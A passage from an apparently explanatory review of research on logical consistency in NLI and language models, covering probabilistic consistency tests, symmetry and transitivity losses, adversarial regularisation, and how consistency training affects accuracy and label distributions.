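For each statement, ModelLog estimates the probability that the model accepts the last word as a valid continuation. The raw probability of a word is often low merely because many other words would also fit, so the method raises it when there are many plausible alternatives. Call the three results p₁, p₂ and p₃. The rule fails only if the model accepts the first two statements and rejects the third. If we treat the three as independent, the probability that the rule holds is

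1 − p₁p₂(1 − p₃)

When all three probabilities are 50%, this equals 7/8, or 87.5%. An item counts as consistent only if the model scores higher than that.

This differs in both directions from counting violations. Suppose that p₁ and p₂ are 90% and p₃ is 80%. A count based on the more probable answer finds no violation, because the model accepts all three statements. But the rule holds with a probability of only 83.8%, so the item fails in ProbCT. If p₁ and p₂ are instead 30% and p₃ is 10%, the model rejects all three true statements, yet the rule holds with a probability of 91.9%, so the item passes vacuously.

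The difference matters for the paper's most surprising result, that larger models often did worse on transitivity. The share of consistent items fell from 81.0% for the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters) to 40.4% for the one with 12 billion. In the Llama 3 family it fell from 52.7% at 1 billion parameters to 35.2% at 8 billion, and in the Qwen3 family from 76.4% at 0.6 billion to 56.4% at 14 billion.

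Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. They examined a simpler rule more closely: a model that accepts "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a" should also accept "mammal". On average, the smallest Gemma model gave the broader word a probability 17 points higher than the narrower one, while the 12-billion-parameter model gave it one 24 points lower. This is probably because people seldom call a retriever a mammal, and larger models predict more accurately what people write. If so, the score partly reflects how common a true statement is, not only whether the model would accept it if asked.

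The negation test is easier to interpret. A model passes an item if it accepts a word after either a statement or its negation, but not after both. With two probabilities, a model beats chance exactly when one is above 50% and the other is below, so the pass mark here gives the same result as counting how many of the two sentences the model accepts. The twelve models passed only 16 to 23% of the items, and model size made little difference. On the rest, they accepted the word in both sentences or in neither.

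All twelve are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The results therefore don't show how often a prompted judge would break the same rules.

### The newest models tested

Jiang and Zhai gave the questions about people in a line to GPT-5.4, the newest model in these studies, and varied its reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model writes before answering. Without reasoning, its answers to the original and rewritten prompts agreed 79.2% of the time, compared with 90.3% when they sent the same prompt twice. With medium effort the figures were 98.4% and 98.8%, so rewriting the prompt added little disagreement beyond the variation between repeated runs. High effort raised agreement between the two versions to 99.4%.

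With 2,048 people in the line, agreement at high effort fell to 67.0%. Accuracy was 94.0% on the original version but 65.0% on the rewritten one. The rewriting followed a different pattern at this length, so length alone may not explain the drop. The task also has a shortcut, because the person at the front is never behind anyone and a single statement about that person can be enough to answer the question. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model followed the chain.

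More reasoning doesn't always help. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* compared GPT-5.4 with no reasoning and with high effort, using queries run in April 2026. The model answered all five versions of a question correctly in 86.6% of cases under both settings, but the results differed by question type. High effort raised this share from 50 to 94% for questions with nested negations and cut it from 92 to 20% for questions about "all" and "some". On the "all" and "some" questions, the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and was wrong each time.

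That answer plays the same role as "neutral" in NLI, and a symmetry test would not detect the change if the model switched to it in both orders.

Both studies of GPT-5.4 asked questions with definite answers instead of asking for the three NLI labels. The three-label results come from older models, the newest being the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Changing only the reasoning effort cut GPT-5.4's rate of conflicting answers from about 21% to less than 1%, so none of these rates can replace measuring the models in use at the end of 2026.

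## Training models to obey the rules, and what happens to accuracy

To test how consistency and accuracy affect each other, researchers can train one model to break fewer rules and then measure its accuracy again. Comparing different models can't show this, because they differ in many other ways. A model can stop breaking a rule either by giving better labels or by avoiding the labels to which the rule applies, so these experiments need to report which labels changed as well as how many violations disappeared.

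### Turning a rule into a loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. For a labelled pair, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the annotators' label. Li and colleagues derive a similar loss from each consistency rule, so that a model can also learn from unlabelled sentences.

The rules are about labels that either hold or don't, but a model produces probabilities. Li and colleagues therefore translate the logical words into arithmetic. If x and y are the probabilities of two statements,

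- "x and y" becomes x × y
- "if x, then y" becomes min(1, y/x)

The second expression equals 1 when y is at least as probable as x, and falls towards 0 as y becomes less probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of this value. For a gold label, the "if" part always holds, so x is 1 and the loss is −log y, the ordinary training loss.

For symmetry, let p be the probability of contradiction for (a,b) and q the probability for (b,a). The rule has to hold in both directions, which gives

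min(1, q/p) × min(1, p/q)

One of these factors is always 1, and the other is the smaller probability divided by the larger. Its negative logarithm is the symmetry loss:

|log p − log q|

If p is 0.80 and q is 0.20, the loss is log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. The loss is the same if p is 0.04 and q is 0.01, although the model would then label neither order a contradiction. The loss therefore affects almost every pair, including pairs that break no rule. Early in training, it was above zero for at least 97% of the unlabelled pairs.

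For transitivity proper, write pE(a,b) for the probability that a entails b. The loss is

max(0, log pE(a,b) + log pE(b,c) − log pE(a,c))

Suppose the model gives the two short steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 but the long step only 0.3. The product of the short steps is 0.72, so the loss is log(0.72/0.3), or 0.88. Raising pE(a,c) to 0.72 removes the loss, but so does lowering pE(a,b) to 0.375. The loss doesn't distinguish between these changes, although for the sentences about the girl and the red ball, the first is an improvement and the second is a new mistake.

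The loss can also be zero when the model breaks the transitivity rule. If the model gives entailment a probability of 0.6 for both (a,b) and (b,c), the product is 0.36, and the loss is zero as long as pE(a,c) is at least 0.36. The model may still label (a,c) neutral with a probability of 0.64, which breaks the rule.

### Fewer violations at the same accuracy

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI, then trained it again with the ordinary loss plus weighted consistency losses. They first applied the symmetry loss to the training pairs and their swapped versions, then also to 100,000 unlabelled caption pairs, and finally added the transitivity loss on 100,000 groups of three captions. They also trained the baseline twice to make the comparison fair. The table shows averages over three runs, with conditional violation rates measured on other captions.

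| Training | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry broken | Transitivity rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 90.3% | 84.0% | 59.7% | 15.2% |
| Plus symmetry on training pairs | 90.3% | 84.1% | 28.1% | 11.6% |
| Plus symmetry on captions | 90.5% | 84.3% | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Plus transitivity on captions | 90.2% | 84.2% | 25.5% | 4.2% |

The global rates fell even further, from 19.3% to 1.1% for symmetry and from 4.5% to 0.6% for transitivity. A model trained with all the losses but only 1% of the labels broke symmetry in 34.0% of cases, far less often than the baseline trained on all the labels. Adding more labelled data of the usual kind therefore seems a poor way to teach symmetry.

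Accuracy hardly moved, and Li and colleagues infer that the test sets don't explicitly measure these properties. SNLI's, for instance, contains no swapped pairs.

They chose the loss weights by accuracy on held-out labelled pairs, which also helped keep accuracy stable. They report that larger weights made accuracy significantly worse, especially on SNLI. The experiment therefore shows that a large gain in consistency is possible without losing accuracy on the standard tests, though it doesn't show that this holds for every such gain.

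### Where the contradictions went

One training run shows how the labels of the 100,000 test pairs changed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| (a,b) labelled entailment | 20,848 | 11,645 |
| (a,b) labelled contradiction | 18,679 | 4,685 |
| (a,b) labelled neutral | 60,473 | 83,670 |
| Contradiction in both orders | 10,712 | 4,025 |
| Contradiction in one order only | 16,091 | 1,302 |

Training removed most of the model's one-sided contradictions, which are pairs it labelled as contradictions in only one order. The number of pairs it labelled as contradictions in both orders also fell, by 62%, so the reduction didn't come from labelling more pairs as contradictions in the other order.

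Predicting fewer contradictions can't explain the whole improvement. If the symmetric and asymmetric contradictions had fallen in the same proportion, the conditional rate would have stayed at 60%, but it fell to 24%. The model's symmetry score also rose from 0.47 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 is the result for random labels with the same frequencies and 1 is perfect.

The gains on transitivity are much smaller after adjusting for the change in label frequencies. The last column of the next table shows the conditional rate divided by the rate for random labels with the same frequencies, where lower is better.

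| Rule | Global rate | Conditional rate | Relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| If E(a,b) and E(b,c), then E(a,c) | 0.7% → 0.2% | 16.0% → 15.1% | 0.20 → 0.17 |
| If E(a,b) and C(b,c), then C(a,c) | 1.8% → 0.2% | 49.6% → 46.5% | 0.61 → 0.49 |
| If N(a,b) and E(b,c), then not C(a,c) | 1.2% → 0.2% | 9.0% → 1.8% | 0.48 → 0.39 |
| If N(a,b) and C(b,c), then not E(a,c) | 1.0% → 0.1% | 9.3% → 4.8% | 0.45 → 0.41 |

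For an entailment followed by a contradiction, the global violation rate fell by about nine tenths, mainly because the share of groups the rule applied to fell from about 3.6% before training to about 0.4% afterwards. When the rule did apply, the trained model still broke it nearly half the time. The conditional rate for all four rules together fell from 15% to 4%, mainly because of the two rules that begin with a neutral pair. A model can break those only by predicting a contradiction or an entailment for (a,c), and after training it predicts both much less often.

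Li and colleagues reply that a shift towards neutral is to be expected with random captions. They add that neutral pairs vastly outnumber the others in the world, while the three labels are equally common in the test sets. They argue that the 7,000 or so neutral pairs in the two test sets are too few to show how a model handles such pairs.

Whether the new neutral labels are right depends on whether the two captions are assumed to describe the same situation. One pair that Minervini and Riedel selected from SNLI is "A man in a suit walks through a train station" and "Two boys ride skateboard", with the correct label given as contradiction in both orders. Under that convention, many random caption pairs would be contradictions, and the model would have been closer to the truth before the extra training. If the captions may describe different scenes, the retrained model is closer. Labelling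 a sample of these pairs would have settled the question, but nobody did so.

Symmetry violations alone showed that at least 8% of the 200,000 labels were wrong before the extra training, and at least 0.7% afterwards. This drop in the lower bound on errors doesn't show that the model became more accurate, because the bound would be zero for a model that labelled every pair neutral.

### Training on consistency alone

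That extreme is a real risk. Li and colleagues report that without any labelled examples, their losses can push every prediction towards neutral.

Rewarding consistency alone can also fail in other kinds of model. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to give the same answer to a question about a medical image when the question is reworded. Training only for agreement between the two wordings made the model give the same answer to every question. Adding a loss for correct answers prevented this, but giving that loss more weight reduced the gain in consistency, and giving it less risked a partial return of the problem.

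A drop in violations is hard to interpret without counting how often the model predicts each label before and after training. Checking accuracy on a standard test set helps only partly, because a model may behave differently on the unlabelled sentences, as BERT did with captions.

### Training on the worst violations

Random sentences seldom test a model where it is weakest, so Minervini and Riedel train it on the self-contradictions that their search finds. The loss is

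label loss + λ × inconsistency

where λ sets the weight of the second part, and the inconsistency is the same measure that guides the search. The search and the training alternate, so that each search looks for weaknesses of the updated model. Minervini and Riedel call this adversarial regularisation. The table gives accuracy before and after 10 further passes through the training data. The last column refers to the 100 SNLI test pairs on which the original version of each model was most inconsistent, together with their swapped versions.

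| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI | Selected pairs and swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 81.0% → 81.1% | 64.0% → 66.7% | 51.5% → 92.5% |
| DAM | 86.3% → 86.4% | 73.3% → 73.5% | 47.4% → 83.3% |
| ESIM | 87.3% → 87.6% | 75.2% → 75.8% | 52.1% → 78.1% |

Minervini and Riedel suggest that SNLI accuracy barely changed because much of it may come from annotation artefacts. But even without artefacts, the models would have little accuracy to gain on a test that has no swapped pairs.

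The gains on the selected pairs are large, but the selection exaggerates them, since almost any change to the model would probably improve such a low score. There is no comparison with a model that had the same further training without the inconsistency loss. Pairs selected using a different model are a fairer test, and on those selected using ESIM, DAM still improved substantially, from 56% to 71%. People labelled the swapped pairs by hand, so this gain is in correctness as well as consistency.

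### A mistake that the rules allow

Wang and colleagues included a model trained this way, which they call ADV, in their swap test on SNLI. The table shows how often it gave the original gold label before and after the swap.

| Gold label | Original order | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| Contradiction | 75.1% | 64.6% |
| Neutral | 70.5% | 50.7% |

In the first row, ADV still answered "entailment" for 86% of the swapped entailments, as if entailment were symmetric, while the other five models did so for only 8 to 42%. ADV also lost 10 points on contradictions, although symmetry of contradiction was one of the rules it had trained on.

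None of the five rules that Minervini and Riedel use forbids entailment in both directions. If a entails b, the rules require only that b not contradict a, so both "entailment" and "neutral" are allowed for the reversed pair. Adding a rule against two-way entailment would be a mistake, because sentences with the same meaning entail each other. The selected test pairs can't reveal wrongly predicted two-way entailment either, because Minervini and Riedel chose them for violations of reflexivity and the rules about contradiction.

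A third sentence can reveal it. "A cat is running" entails "An animal is running". If the model also predicts that "An animal is running" entails "A dog is running", transitivity requires the cat sentence to entail the dog sentence. If it labels them a contradiction instead, it has broken the rule. Transitivity is one of the five rules, but the training only helps if the search finds sentences like these.

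It is unclear whether adversarial regularisation caused ADV's behaviour, because Wang and colleagues didn't test the same network without it. They call for further investigation. The training run may simply have gone badly, since ADV's accuracy in the original order averages 77% across the three labels, well below the 81 to 88% that Minervini and Riedel report for their regularised models.

### Changing the data or the network

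A simpler method is to swap the premise and hypothesis in some of the training pairs. Wang and colleagues did this with 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the contradictory and neutral pairs in MultiNLI, then tested the models on sets designed to expose particular weaknesses. Swapping 75% of the pairs raised InferSent's score on antonyms from 23 to 28% and hardly changed most of its other scores. Swapping all of them lowered KIM's score on a negation test from 51 to 39% and ESIM's score on sentences with spelling errors from 57 to 37%.

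The method may have created a new artefact. Entailed pairs kept their original order, so once all the other pairs were swapped, the premise came from MultiNLI's source texts only if the label was entailment. A model could learn to recognise the source text and ignore the meaning. It would then answer "entailment" for nearly every ordinary pair and get about a third right, which is close to ESIM's 37%. Treating neutral as symmetric also mislabels some swapped pairs.

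Mitchell and colleagues changed the network instead of the data. DAM turns each sentence into a vector, joins the two vectors in order and computes the three labels from the result. S-DAM, the symmetric version, makes two decisions. It first decides between contradiction and everything else, using

t(premise, hypothesis) + t(hypothesis, premise)

where t is the same trained function both times. Swapping the sentences only exchanges the two terms, so the probability of contradiction stays exactly the same. The network then divides the remaining probability between entailment and neutral, and this second decision does depend on the order.

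S-DAM recognised more of the reversed contradictions than DAM (85% against 78%), but it was less accurate on the whole SNLI test set with the sentences in their original order (85.95% against 86.71%). The drop in accuracy is about 75 pairs, and without repeated training runs we can't tell whether it is due to the design or chance.

Because the symmetry is built in, it holds for every pair of sentences, including kinds that never appeared in training, which a loss can't guarantee. However, equal probabilities don't always mean equal labels. For example, contradiction could have a probability of 0.40 in both orders. If entailment and neutral have 0.30 each in one order, the label is "contradiction", but if they have 0.05 and 0.55 in the other, it is "neutral". A stricter version could answer "contradiction" only when its probability exceeds one half, which would make the contradiction labels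 symmetric too. Transitivity is harder to build in this way because it links three pairs that the network processes separately.

### Language models trained on consistent preferences

Recent work has applied similar ideas to language models, mostly on tasks other than NLI. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, trained Llama 3 8B to choose the better of two summaries. In this task, transitivity means that preferences never form a cycle. The counterpart of symmetry is commutativity, which means the model should choose the same summary whichever comes first. A third property, negation invariance, requires the model to reverse its answer when asked which summary is worse.

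The training data started as about 15,000 human comparisons of summaries, with 10% flipped at random to imitate careless annotation. The REPAIR method ranks the summaries by how often each one won, then replaces the original comparisons with about 31,000 that all agree with the ranking. A further version adds the same number of questions about which summary is worse. Transitivity in the table is the share of groups of five summaries without a cycle.

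| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Comparisons with 10% flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Consistent comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Consistent comparisons and negated questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on the task, even with inconsistent data, produced most of the gain in transitivity and commutativity. Making the comparisons consistent added about three points to each and did not change agreement with people. Part of this small gain may come from the consistent set having twice as many comparisons.

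Negation invariance improved only when the training data included negated questions. In their survey of such methods, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve another, and note that most methods target only one. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on symmetry also reduced transitivity violations, though much of that may be because the model predicted fewer contradictions.

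### Choosing which answer should change

A symmetry loss doesn't determine which of two conflicting labels to change. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) make that choice explicit in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They asked language models whether a chatbot's reply violates any of 57 rules, first all together and then one rule at a time. A reply that violates any rule violates the whole set, so the overall verdict should follow from the separate ones. But the models were more lenient when given all the rules at once.

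Liao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 4 31B, rewarding overall verdicts that agreed with the original model's verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency on new cases fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. As the researchers intended, training changed far more of the overall verdicts (36.4%) than of the verdicts on single rules (3.7%). The trained model still used all three possible answers ("yes", "no" and "unsure"), so it had not collapsed to one answer.

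Liao and colleagues trained the model's overall verdicts to match the ones it gives when it sees one rule at a time. The results don't show that the new verdicts are better. The study reports no accuracy because the task has no correct answers, and Liao and colleagues consider it equally valid to train in the opposite direction. If the model is too strict when it sees one rule at a time, the training has made its overall verdicts too strict as well.

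The trained model also used more reasoning tokens, 2,200 on average instead of 1,600, which may explain some of the gain. Extra reasoning can raise consistency without raising accuracy. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-5.4-mini became more consistent across versions of the same question but slightly less accurate when reasoning was turned on.

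### When accuracy does improve

Consistency training can raise accuracy if the rules connect what a model learns in training to the questions it is tested on. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether birds have wings, but no when asked whether a magpie has wings. The correct third answer follows from a rule linking birds to wings, so a model that learns to obey the rule also gets that answer right.

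*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) reports that training a version of Macaw on known facts, with a loss that penalises answers inconsistent with the rules, improved both its factual accuracy and its consistency on things absent from the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the known facts did worse. About 90% of the statements in the training data were false, and the fine-tuned model tended to call everything false.

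Accuracy can also rise when the test includes altered versions of its questions. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), extra training on negation made BERT and RoBERTa 1.8 to 9.3% more accurate on a question-answering benchmark that includes edited passages. Group consistency, which requires correct answers across related versions, improved for every model. The two measures overlap on such a test because a model that fails on an edited version also loses accuracy.

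Tests of this kind have to keep questions related to the test questions out of the training data. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a benchmark of questions with and without negation that keeps all versions of a question in the same part of the data. If one version were in the training set and another in the test set, a model could seem to have learned how negation works when it had only remembered the original question.
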